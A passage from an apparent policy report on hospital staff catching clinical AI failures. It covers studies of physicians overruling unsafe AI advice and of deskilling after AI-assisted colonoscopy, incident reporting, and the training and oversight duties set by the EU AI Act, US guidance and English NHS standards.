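The article's abstract compares the 92% with the 29% of safe recommendations that physicians would have stopped, but only the 92% includes requests for help. Physicians asked for a senior opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, so the equivalent figure is between 36% and 65%.

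The fair comparison, between 83% and 29%, still shows that the physicians could tell safe advice from unsafe. But if a system gave 1,000 recommendations and 50 were unsafe, physicians who behaved like this would stop about 42 of the unsafe ones and 276 of the safe ones. Not all of those 276 would be mistakes, because the physicians' own first choices of dose varied widely for the same patient, and some probably preferred a different but equally reasonable plan.

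Junior physicians made up for inexperience by asking for help. Those with less than five years in intensive care asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the others. When requests for help counted as a safe response, the junior physicians did at least as well as the senior ones (94% and 91%). However, Festor and colleagues assumed that the senior physician consulted would reject the unsafe advice. The experiment recorded only the request, whereas on a real night shift a colleague must also be available to respond.

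Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the physicians. After an unsafe recommendation, these physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more than after a safe one. They did not spend more time on the system's explanations, and did not go back to the chart or the monitor to find out why the advice might be wrong.

This may be less worrying than it sounds, because the physicians had already studied the chart and monitor and chosen a dose before the advice arrived. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert before examining the patient has to do that examination afterwards.

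Each physician had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the "nurse" made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe treatment they had meant to stop. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the system's benefits, its limits and the legal position could have prevented this, but they did not test one. Hart was probably in a harder position, because the person insisting was the supervisor.

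Results are likely to be worse on real wards. The physicians had no time limit, the unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers had told them that the system had worked well on past records but had not been trialled in live use.

### A fallback that staff no longer practise

Staff who overrule or switch off an AI system need to still be able to do the work without it. The best-known evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

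Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the software was on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI and compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after.

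The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so any loss seems to have been in less advanced growths. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few to compare.

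The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, and critics have suggested several other explanations:

- The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that tiredness or shorter examinations could have lowered detection.
- Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking at the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which could strongly affect how much they found.
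- Patients differed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou thinks that other differences probably remain.
- Sánchez adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more at centres where they had been higher at the start. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that finds unusually many adenomas in one quarter will usually find fewer in the next. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits. A reminder might correct a habit, but staff would need practice to restore a lost skill.

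A newer trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | The same |
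| Without AI, before | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | Not part of the main comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Meaning of "afterwards" | AI still in use on other days | AI removed | AI removed |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of a detection after AI were 0.93 times those before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A loss as large as the adjusted Polish one, 0.69, therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although a small one remains possible. These doctors also found no more with AI than without it, and may never have come to depend on it. Pedersen and colleagues describe a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that result a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors may have improved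 with time.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss, if real, may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would help a clinic that permanently stops using AI, but it doesn't help much in an outage, when staff were using the system until very recently, as in Poland. The Norwegian doctors aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in the period after AI, so most had time to readjust.

Even at face value, the Polish result is a reason to prepare for days when the AI is unavailable, not a reason to stop using it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic gained 8.1 points with AI and lost 6 without it, it would still find more adenomas than if it had never used AI, unless the AI was unavailable for more than about 57% of examinations.

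### How much work to do without AI

Ong and colleagues propose that clinicians do a minimum amount of their work without AI. They draw on aviation, where pilots practise flying manually on routine flights when the workload is low or the weather is good. Hospitals could set quotas of cases without AI and use the results as a baseline for detecting decline. Britain's diabetic eye screening programme already tests its human graders regularly, but Ong and colleagues say that most clinicians face no such check after passing their specialist exams.

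The proposal does not say how large the quota should be, and judging by the Polish figures, a quota might not be enough. In the months after the software arrived, doctors did 47% of examinations (648 of 1,382) without AI, which is more than most hospitals would require, yet detection still fell. If exposure to AI caused the fall, this much unaided work did not prevent it. Pilots know when they are practising manual flying, and clinicians may also need to know that their unaided work is practice and to get prompt feedback on what they missed.

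Quotas are also a weak way to measure decline in one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies by the same doctor before and 820 after. It could detect a decline much sooner by pooling its doctors' results, or by giving each doctor a fixed set of recorded examinations in which experts have marked every growth.

### Rehearsing a day without the system

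A quota maintains individual skill, but an outage also tests whether the department can work together without the system. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire told the Science Media Centre that if a cyber-attack suddenly removed AI support, clinicians used to it might perform worse than they did before they had it.

For departments that use AI routinely, Ong and colleagues suggest "surprise breaks" from it to see whether staff can work safely without it. They report no results from a hospital that has tried this, so it is unclear whether such breaks prepare staff for a real outage. Days without AI are practicable, since the software in the Polish centres switched off automatically according to the date. But those days were part of a trial of the software, and nobody used them to rehearse a response.

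An unannounced break during real patient care is risky. With a sepsis alert, a hospital could reduce the risk by leaving the model running but hiding its scores from everyone except one rapid-response nurse, who would step in if a patient scored above the threshold and nobody had acted. This would also let the hospital count the cases that staff miss without the alert. The drill should test practical details that a tabletop exercise tends to skip, such as how long it takes for staff on every ward to hear that the alert is off, and whether anyone answers the number on the notice.

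Outage drills prepare staff only for losing the system. A department also needs drills in which the system keeps running but gives wrong results, and someone has to decide to stop it.

### Why suspected AI errors go unrecorded

Hospital staff usually report incidents up a chain. *Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system* describes the chain at Tsukazaki Hospital in Japan, which uses AI to check patients and materials before eye surgery. Staff must report an incident to their department head in person. The head records the date, place and details without the reporter's name, and classifies the event as an error or a near miss. If it was an error, the person involved submits a written report to the medical safety committee, which can hold an informal hearing and introduce preventive measures.

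An AI error that someone catches in time is a near miss. In a chain like this one, a report of it might never get past the department head. Yet near misses such as Hart's are the best chance to correct a dangerous protocol before it harms anyone.

Outside the hospital, reports can go to state agencies such as Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority or to medical device regulators. These reports are often of limited use for learning about AI. According to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, reports of AI events typically consist of automatic logs of each step the software took. The logs may not record what was happening on the ward, which makes the error hard to interpret or reproduce. Drug reports are much more detailed and include the dose, the batch number, the patient's other medicines and how staff managed the reaction.

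*From model failure to system harm* adds that reports often don't make it possible to separate the AI's contribution from everything else that went wrong. It proposes a list of details that each report should contain. The public record of the dialysis case lacks many of them:

| Detail | Dialysis case, as published |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Not given |
| Data that the system received | Not given |
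| Output | A sepsis flag |
| What the user did | Refused to give the fluids |
| What happened next | Dopamine in one account, slow fluids in the other |
| Severity | No harm reported |
| Correction to the system or protocol | Not given |
| Number of similar patients flagged | Not given |

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry on the case in a public collection, is based on the Scientific American article. Its editors had no date for the event, so they used the article's publication date, 17 February 2026. Anyone counting incidents by year would place this one in 2026, although Hart described it to the Associated Press in 2025 and it happened before that.

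Voluntary reports and manual reviews detect under 10% of safety problems, according to the 2023 article *Bending the patient safety curve*. That figure covers safety problems of all kinds, and the share for AI errors could be higher or lower. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* attributes under-reporting by nurses to workload, a culture of blame and limited feedback on the reports they send. For medical devices, *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* adds that staff may not connect the event with the device or know how to report it.

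AI makes some of these obstacles worse. A nurse who suspects that an alert was wrong may feel that a suspicion isn't enough to report, and a doctor who reports an AI scribe's error may not have the software's version number. Reports are also hard to combine because staff describe similar events in different words. *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era* lists free text and the lack of standard terms as two of the main obstacles to learning from incidents.

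A hospital could reduce the burden by dividing the work. The nurse would tick "suspected AI error" and record the patient, the time, what the screen showed and what staff did, without having to prove that the system was at fault. The IT department would add the system's version and logs. One named person would then tell the nurse what the hospital had found and warn other wards if the same fault could affect their patients.

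## Legal and professional duties to inform and train staff

A hospital that simulates AI failures for its nurses and sends notices to its laboratory is probably doing more than the law requires. How much more depends on whom it must inform or train, about what and when, and whether the duty covers recognising failures. In the European Union, the United States and England, the duties mostly concern people who operate an AI system and rarely extend to the pharmacist or laboratory scientist who works with its results.

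### The EU's weaker literacy duty

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts duties on providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, such as hospitals, which use them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

One change was to Article 4, on AI literacy. The old wording, in the European Commission's *Article 4*, required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate and use AI systems on their behalf. A new sentence adds that the duty "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level" of literacy in any individual.

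Under the new text, a regulator can no longer ask whether a hospital's nurses know enough, only whether the hospital did something to help them learn. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) expects organisations to document their training and awareness programmes, but not to certify anyone's competence.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed to replace the duty with an instruction to itself and the member states to encourage literacy, and the European Parliament insisted on keeping a softer version of the duty. The European Union justified the change mainly by the burden on smaller enterprises, but a university hospital with thousands of employees gets the same relief.

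Hospital staff may not have lost much, because general literacy training does not reliably stop clinicians from being misled by AI. But "sufficient" was the only word in Article 4 that a union or regulator could have used to demand a test of whether staff catch AI errors.

The article has applied since February 2025. Its great strength is that it covers ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones, so it applies to chatbots and AI scribes that no regulator treats as medical devices.

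It is less clear which staff the duty covers. The text refers to "their staff and other persons dealing with the operation and use of AI systems". The word "other" suggests that the staff also deal with operation and use. On that reading, the duty covers the nurse who answers a sepsis alert but not the pharmacist who fills the resulting order. A hospital is free to read "their staff" as everyone it employs, but the narrower reading seems more natural.

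The Act's definition of literacy gives some support to the wider reading. *AI literacy*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the definition, which mentions the understanding that providers, deployers and "affected persons" need. It also includes awareness of the risks of AI and the "possible harm it can cause". However, Article 4 does not say that a deployer must give this understanding to everyone affected.

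Article 4 also leaves the content of the training open. Hospitals must take into account what staff already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. A hospital would therefore struggle to justify giving its sepsis nurses the same online module as its accounts department. But the article does not mention recognising failures, set an interval for refresher training, or require a new session when the software changes. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and many hospitals will probably copy them, so a single example that includes a staged error could influence training more than the wording of the article.

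### Which hospital systems are high-risk, and from when

The stricter duties apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act.

Most medical AI falls under the product route. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI software counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device before it is sold. That includes most diagnostic imaging and decision-support software. Some low-risk devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, do not count as high-risk under this rule.

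Annex III covers stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education. In healthcare, its main entry is software for triaging emergency patients.

A sepsis alert sold in Europe would therefore almost certainly be high-risk. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not be, and a general chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser is not. Only Article 4 covers staff who use those tools, even though a scribe can record the wrong drug.

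The 2026 amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". The term now excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health. The status of AI image reconstruction inside a scanner is likely to be disputed. A manufacturer might describe it as performance optimisation, but it can endanger a patient by smoothing away a small lesion.

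The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. A triage tool that is also a medical device could fall into both groups, and the amended article on dates does not specify which date would apply.

Older systems may be exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. For example, a manufacturer might sell the first unit of a sepsis alert in March 2028, and a private hospital might buy the same model in 2030. If the design has not changed significantly, the duties do not apply to that hospital's use of it, because the European Union goes by the date the first unit was sold.

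Under a separate rule, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether a public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on national law. If it does, its nurses could be entitled to trained oversight of an alert that a private clinic may use without such oversight. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to avoid major redesigns, including some that might make a system safer.

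### Trained people with the authority to intervene

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a hospital that uses a high-risk system. It requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The 2026 amendment did not change this wording.

The duty covers only the people the hospital assigns to oversight. The hospital could assign every nurse who answers sepsis alerts, or just one office-based doctor who reviews a weekly report. Article 26 lets hospitals organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider recommends. Assigning only the doctor would make little sense for an alert that a nurse must answer within minutes, but the text does not clearly forbid it.

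"Authority" may be the most useful word in the sentence. When Adam Hart refused to give fluids to the dialysis patient in Nevada, he had the competence to see the danger but no clear right to overrule the alert. If a European hospital named its nurses as overseers but let supervisors insist on the alert's protocol, it would struggle to show that the nurses had authority.

Article 26 does not specify what the training must contain, so the best guide is Article 14, which sets out how providers must design high-risk systems for oversight. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, detect anomalies and malfunctions, and disregard its output or stop it. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not expressly require hospitals to cover failures in their training, but there is a good argument that they must, because someone who cannot recognise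 a malfunction can hardly have the "necessary competence" to oversee the system.

The argument does not establish how a hospital should teach staff to recognise failures. A hospital could claim that a slide defining automation bias is enough because it makes staff aware of the bias, even though most of the Berlin students who received only a warning overlooked the first missed alarm.

In practice, the supplier may determine what training a hospital must give, because Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow a high-risk system's instructions for use. If the instructions for a sepsis alert required hospitals to train every user with simulated failures, a hospital that skipped the training would breach that duty. If they recommended a ten-minute video, showing the video would probably be enough.

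Some other parts of Article 26 affect staff indirectly. A hospital that controls a system's input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. The laboratory produces much of the data for the sepsis alert. The article does not require the hospital to inform laboratory staff, but it is difficult to see how the hospital could meet its duty without doing so.

Deployers must also monitor how the system works. If a hospital has reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights of the kind the Act describes, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend the system. The hospital can do this only if ward staff report what they see.

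The duty to suspend could also create a dilemma for hospitals, because switching off even a faulty sepsis alert may do more harm than good if staff no longer screen patients themselves. A hospital can avoid this dilemma and comply with the duty if its staff have practised screening without the alert.

Deployers that breach their duties under Article 26 of the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Act sets no such fine for breaches of Article 4, the literacy duty. It leaves those penalties to the member states, which may choose to warn rather than fine.

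### Is a ward nurse "subject to" a diagnostic system?

Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to tell affected staff and their representatives, before using a high-risk AI system at work, that they will be "subject to the use" of it. It is unclear whether a ward nurse who acts on a sepsis score all night is "subject to" the system that produced it. No court can have applied the duty yet, because it does not start until December 2027 at the earliest.

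In ordinary English, the patient is subject to the system, and the nurse uses it. Article 26(11) supports this reading. It requires deployers of Annex III systems that help make decisions about people to inform those people that they are "subject to the use" of the system. The phrase there clearly means a person whom the system assesses, such as a job applicant, and lawyers normally assume that a phrase has the same meaning throughout an article.

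The purpose of the duty supports the same reading. According to *Recital 92*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the right to this information is "ancillary and necessary to the objective of protecting fundamental rights". Software that allocates shifts or rates performance can affect a nurse's rights to privacy and equal treatment, whereas a patient's sepsis score normally does not. Articles 4 and 26(2) already give some protection to nurses who operate the alert, so a court would not need to interpret Article 26(7) broadly to protect them.

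The main argument for including the nurse is that Article 26(7) covers every high-risk system at the workplace, including medical devices, whereas Article 26(11) applies only to systems in Annex III. If lawmakers had wanted Article 26(7) to cover only software that manages workers, they could have referred to the employment entry in Annex III. Recital 92 also refers to informing workers about the planned deployment of high-risk systems at the workplace, without limiting this to systems that assess them. In its plain-language summary of Article 26, the European Commission says that employers must notify affected workers if the system is used in the workplace. A nurse could reasonably take that to include the sepsis alert, but the Commission adds that its summaries are not legally binding.

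A better explanation for the broad scope is that the Act's high-risk duties originally also covered AI in machinery, and a factory worker beside a robot is physically subject to it. The 2026 amendment removed machinery from these duties, which leaves fewer products to which the broad wording could naturally apply. However, it would be odd if moving machinery to another list had extended an unamended paragraph to ward nurses.

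Article 26(7) probably does not cover a nurse who only acts on the system's output. That changes if the hospital also uses the system to judge the nurse. The sepsis software in San Diego, for example, recorded how nurses answered each alert. If a hospital used such records to rate nurses' speed or diligence, the nurses would be subject to the system however the article is read, and the use might also count as high-risk under the employment entry.

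CONCERN, the warning system that estimates risk from patterns in nurses' record-keeping, is an intermediate case because it analyses what nurses do in order to assess the patient. A cautious hospital would tell its nurses about it.

The pharmacist, the phlebotomist and the laboratory scientist have a weaker claim than the nurse, because they may never see the output. Even if all four qualified, they would gain very little, because the employer has to tell them only that they will be subject to the system, and only before its first use. The paragraph does not require a list of known failures, a number to call or a message when the threshold changes, all of which a useful notice would contain.

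National law may entitle staff to more information. The Act leaves existing rights to information and consultation in place, including those under a 2002 EU directive. In Germany, for example, employers must inform the works council in good time about planned working procedures that use AI, whether or not the AI assesses employees. That information goes to the employees' representatives, so individual staff still depend on someone to pass it on.

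### A revision that could remove the duties for medical devices

Hospitals preparing for August 2028 may find that Article 26 never applies to their medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the EU's rules on medical devices and laboratory tests. The proposal would move both from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a handful of the Act's articles, on classification, real-world testing and changes to other laws, apply to products in Section B.

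Article 26 is not among them, so its duties on trained oversight, monitoring and informing workers would no longer apply to hospitals' use of AI medical devices. Read literally, the list also excludes Article 4, so a hospital would have to support its staff's AI literacy for a chatbot that drafts letters but not for a device that detects sepsis. This result may be unintended, and most hospitals use enough other AI to need a literacy programme anyway.

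The Commission justifies the change by saying that two overlapping sets of rules could stifle innovation. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) quotes this reasoning in its *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026) and asks for the whole change to be dropped. It objects that safeguards such as human oversight and training for deployers would not apply, and points out that the Act already lets manufacturers combine the paperwork for both sets of rules.

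The overlap argument is reasonable for manufacturers, which must satisfy two regimes, but not for hospitals. The German Medical Association (2026) notes that EU device law has no concept of a deployer and no deployer duties, so removing Article 26 would leave a gap.

The Commission could write AI requirements into device law later, and would then have to "take into account" the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The German doctors consider those words too weak. They want the revised law to explicitly include human oversight and deployers' duties, and they want no change to take effect until the replacement rules are in force.

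The European Union's treatment of machinery suggests that they are right to worry. When the EU moved machinery to Section B in July, it told the Commission to copy a list of the Act's requirements into machinery law. The list covers product design and several provider duties, but not Article 26.

The revision is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, as the Romanian news site Calea Europeană reported in *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee supports removing duplicate requirements for AI devices and wants the Commission to write tailored rules. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, which might restore part of Article 26. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17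 December, and negotiations with the member states would follow.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned on the day of the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from independent testing, but others have given the same warning.

A change in this direction is far from certain. According to Taylor Wessing, Parliament tried to move medical devices to Section B during the negotiations on the July amendment, but the final compromise left them where they were. The compromise did give the Commission the power to limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already offers equal protection, with a deadline of 2 August 2027. This power covers the rules on instructions for use and on design for oversight, but not Article 26. If the Commission used it widely, hospitals would still have to assign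 trained overseers, but might get less information from the supplier to train them with.

### American guidance for hospitals

The United States has no equivalent of Article 26, and the most important document for hospitals there, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, is voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published it in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The last of the document's seven subjects is education and training.

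Under the guidance, hospitals should give users "role-specific training" on each tool and, at a minimum, define and document how users will get that training and the tool's documentation. For all other staff, hospitals "should consider" programmes in AI literacy. A hospital therefore need only consider such a programme for a pharmacist who never opens the sepsis alert.

It covers more tools than the EU's high-risk category, including AI scribes, scheduling software and billing tools as well as diagnostic systems. An American hospital that followed it would therefore train doctors to use a scribe, while a European hospital might have to do so only under Article 4.

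The guidance only briefly covers telling staff that an AI system is in use. It says that a hospital's policies should address transparency for staff and patients, including how the hospital uses AI tools, and that staff should know where to find information about a tool. A page on an internal website would meet the second recommendation. The guidance also suggests that the team governing AI could include people who represent the needs of those affected, including staff. A laboratory scientist on that team might do more good than the web page.

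The guidance leaves hospitals to decide which tools require training before they go live and which may need regular training. It recommends that suppliers tell the people who monitor a tool about changes to the model, so that they can check its performance again. It includes no recommendation that hospitals also tell ward staff, and nurses may be relying on old performance figures.

The Joint Commission and CHAI treat recognising failures mostly as a hoped-for result of training. They say users should learn about a tool's limitations, and they expect educated staff to become "vigilant in identifying and mitigating potential biases or errors". They based their document on a meeting with healthcare groups, a survey of accredited hospitals, existing frameworks and academic research. They cite no trial in which such training made staff more vigilant, and do not recommend testing whether it has.

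The section on reporting is more concrete. Under it, hospitals should treat an unsafe recommendation, or a serious loss of performance after an update, like any other patient safety event. The section explicitly includes near misses, which would cover a case like Hart's. Hospitals should record these events internally and, where appropriate, share them without names through an independent body.

All of this guidance is advisory. When it appeared, its sponsors promised more detailed playbooks with recommended controls and examples, followed by a voluntary certification based on them. Even if many hospitals became certified, those with the least training might be the ones that chose not to apply. Still, hospitals have some reason to follow guidance from the organisation that accredits them, and a patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

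### What federal rules, state laws and union contracts add

Federal device rules require manufacturers to label prescription devices with the hazards and precautions that a licensed practitioner needs to know to use them safely. The labelling may therefore describe a sepsis product's known weaknesses, but the rules do not oblige the hospital to teach them to staff. The rules also do not cover decision-support software that the law excludes from the definition of a device.

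A 2024 federal rule partly filled that gap. It required developers of certified patient-record software to give users access to information about the predictive models they supply, such as the intended use and cautions against other uses. In December 2025 the responsible agency proposed abolishing these "model card" requirements as part of a deregulation package.

State laws have tended to focus on informing patients. California requires health facilities to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. A 2025 Texas law requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to tell the patient and to review the records the AI creates for errors, but it does not require employers to teach them how. Neither law requires hospitals to tell other staff, such as pharmacists, about the AI systems disclosed to patients.

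Union contracts can go further because they cover staff. In private hospitals with a union, federal labour law generally requires the employer to bargain over significant changes to working conditions, and a contract can also guarantee notice of new technology. The protection from discipline that National Nurses United is seeking would make this notice more useful because nurses could safely act on it.

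A union contract binds only the employers that sign it and covers only the staff the union represents. If nurses win a clause requiring notice about AI tools and the laboratory staff have no union, the hospital can inform the nurses without informing the laboratory staff. A clause about job losses or surveillance may not cover malfunctions, so a union that wants safer care needs to ask for notice, the conditions under which the tools fail, the dates of updates and the right to overrule the tools.

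### English safety standards and the supplier's course

NHS organisations in England must follow a clinical safety standard called DCB0160 when they introduce health software, whether or not it uses AI. A companion standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. Under DCB0160, a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees a log of the ways the software could harm patients and the measures that reduce each risk.

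The hazard log is a promising place for failure training because it links each hazard to specific measures. For the sepsis alert, one entry might describe the laboratory link dropping while scores look normal, and list a simulated shift for nurses as one of the measures. The entry could equally name the laboratory as the group to warn. But the standard lets the organisation choose the measures, so if the safety officer writes "user training" beside every hazard, the log will look complete whatever the training contains.

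NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes applies the same standards to documentation tools. Under the guidance, organisations should train the staff who use a scribe, and users should check its output before relying on it. These expectations cover the clinician who signs the note, but not colleagues who read it later. English doctors are still better served in this respect than many European colleagues, whose scribes may fall outside the high-risk rules.

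Reports published in 2022 by the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England on preparing the NHS workforce for AI found that hospitals left product training largely to suppliers, with no standard for what it should cover. Neither DCB0160 nor the scribe guidance sets a syllabus or a test that a supplier's course must meet. A supplier knows its product best, but it also has a reason to show the product succeeding. The EU's reliance on instructions for use creates much the same problem.

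Professional codes put the remaining responsibility on individuals. British nurses must recognise the limits of their competence and ask for help when they reach them. The German Medical Association similarly holds that doctors remain responsible for all diagnosis and treatment, including the recommendations of AI, and cannot delegate that task. It concludes from this that doctors must be able to oversee the process. Nurses can be held to account under their code for following a wrong alert, but only the hospital can give them the training and authority not to follow it.

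### The duties compared

The table applies the four questions to each instrument. The EU entries follow the law in force on 5 December 2026, before any change to the rules on medical devices.

| Instrument | Who must be told or trained | About what | When | Does it cover recognising failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who operate or use AI, and possibly others | AI literacy, suited to the context | Since February 2025, with no set interval | Only general awareness of risks and harm |
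| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | People to whom the hospital assigns oversight | Whatever they need to oversee the system | From December 2027 (stand-alone) or August 2028 (devices), later or never for some older systems | Probably, when read with Article 14 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(7) | Workers "subject to" a high-risk system, and their representatives | That they will be subject to it | Before first use, from the same dates | No |
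| EU device revision, as the Commission proposed it | Nobody, unless later rules add a duty | Not specified | Not yet law | No |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (voluntary) | Users. Hospitals should consider literacy for all staff | Proper use, limitations, policies | Before launch or regularly, as the hospital decides | As an aim, without a test |
| US device labelling | Practitioners, through the manufacturer's label | Hazards and precautions | When the manufacturer supplies the device | Known hazards, but no training |
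| California and Texas laws | Patients | That AI wrote a message or helped in diagnosis | When the practitioner or facility uses it | No, though Texas practitioners must review AI-created records |
| US union contract with a notice clause | The union or the staff it represents | Whatever the clause lists | Whenever the clause requires | Only if the union negotiates it |
| DCB0160 (England) | Whoever the hospital's safety measures name | Hazards of the particular software | Before launch, and again when the software changes | If the hazard log includes it |
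| NHS England scribe guidance | Staff who use the scribe | Safe use and checking of notes | Before use | Yes, for the person who checks the note |

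## How far safety should depend on staff vigilance

Laws and guidance in Europe, the United States and England mostly rely on trained staff to catch AI failures. Whether hospitals should rely so heavily on staff depends partly on what else could catch those failures.

### What staff know and the system does not

Staff have information that never reaches the software. *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024) describes this for a system that spots deteriorating patients. The algorithm has only electronic data, while a nurse can look at the patient from the end of the bed and talk to them. Adam Hart in Nevada saw a dialysis catheter that the sepsis protocol did not account for.

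Staff are also present when something breaks. The Pennsylvania nurse who sent a test page on a Sunday night found a fault nobody had planned for, and could keep watching the patient in the meantime.

Accurate software does not always make up for the weaknesses of human judgement. Ambulance call handlers miss more than 25% of cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital, according to Habli and colleagues. AI systems that detect these arrests can do very well on past calls, but have not demonstrably improved results in live use. Habli and colleagues would rather use AI to clean up a bad phone line or slurred speech, so that the call handler can understand what is wrong.

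This is a good argument for using what staff know, but a weaker one for making them check the AI's output. Habli and colleagues complain that developers often build the software first and add a clinician at the end as a "bolt-on" safety measure. That clinician can either repeat most of the work the AI was supposed to save or trust the AI. A nurse adds much more information by examining the patient before reading the score than by only reading the score and clicking "agree".

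### Why vigilance is a weak safeguard

Experienced mammogram readers missed cancers they had found without AI, and most of the Berlin students who had only been warned about missed alarms overlooked the first one. Staff who rarely work unaided may also lose some of the skill they need to check the AI's output.

Better software also makes checking harder, because errors become rare. If a check takes two minutes and staff catch 60% of errors, they spend about 67 minutes checking for each error they catch when the system is wrong once in 20 outputs, and about 56 hours when it is wrong once in 1,000. That time would be well spent if every caught error saved a life, but most errors harm nobody. Staff would probably start to skip checks, and those who kept checking would probably catch a smaller share of errors, because people search less well for things they almost never find.

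Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, conclude that automation bias and the burden of checking create weaknesses that "cannot be mitigated solely through traditional safety training". Their article is a proposal with no data of its own, but the Berlin results also suggest that training alone is not enough, since almost one student in five missed the first silent failure even after practising with such failures.

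### How medical-device standards rank safety measures

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to consider safety measures in a fixed order. They should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures, such as alarms, where a risk remains. Safety information and, where appropriate, training come last. EU device law uses the same order.

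| Priority | Sepsis alert | AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | The alert cannot trigger a standard fluid order for a dialysis patient | The software cannot write an examination section for a telephone call |
| Protective measure | The screen shows "no valid score" when laboratory results stop arriving | The doctor has to confirm each drug and dose before signing |
| Information and training | Nurses practise a shift in which the laboratory link has failed | Doctors practise finding invented text and omissions |

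The entries for the two products illustrate why the order makes sense. A block on fluid orders for dialysis patients works at four in the morning and for an agency nurse on a first shift, while training works only if the nurse attended, remembers it and is paying attention at that moment. In Nevada, such a block would have spared Hart the argument with the charge nurse.

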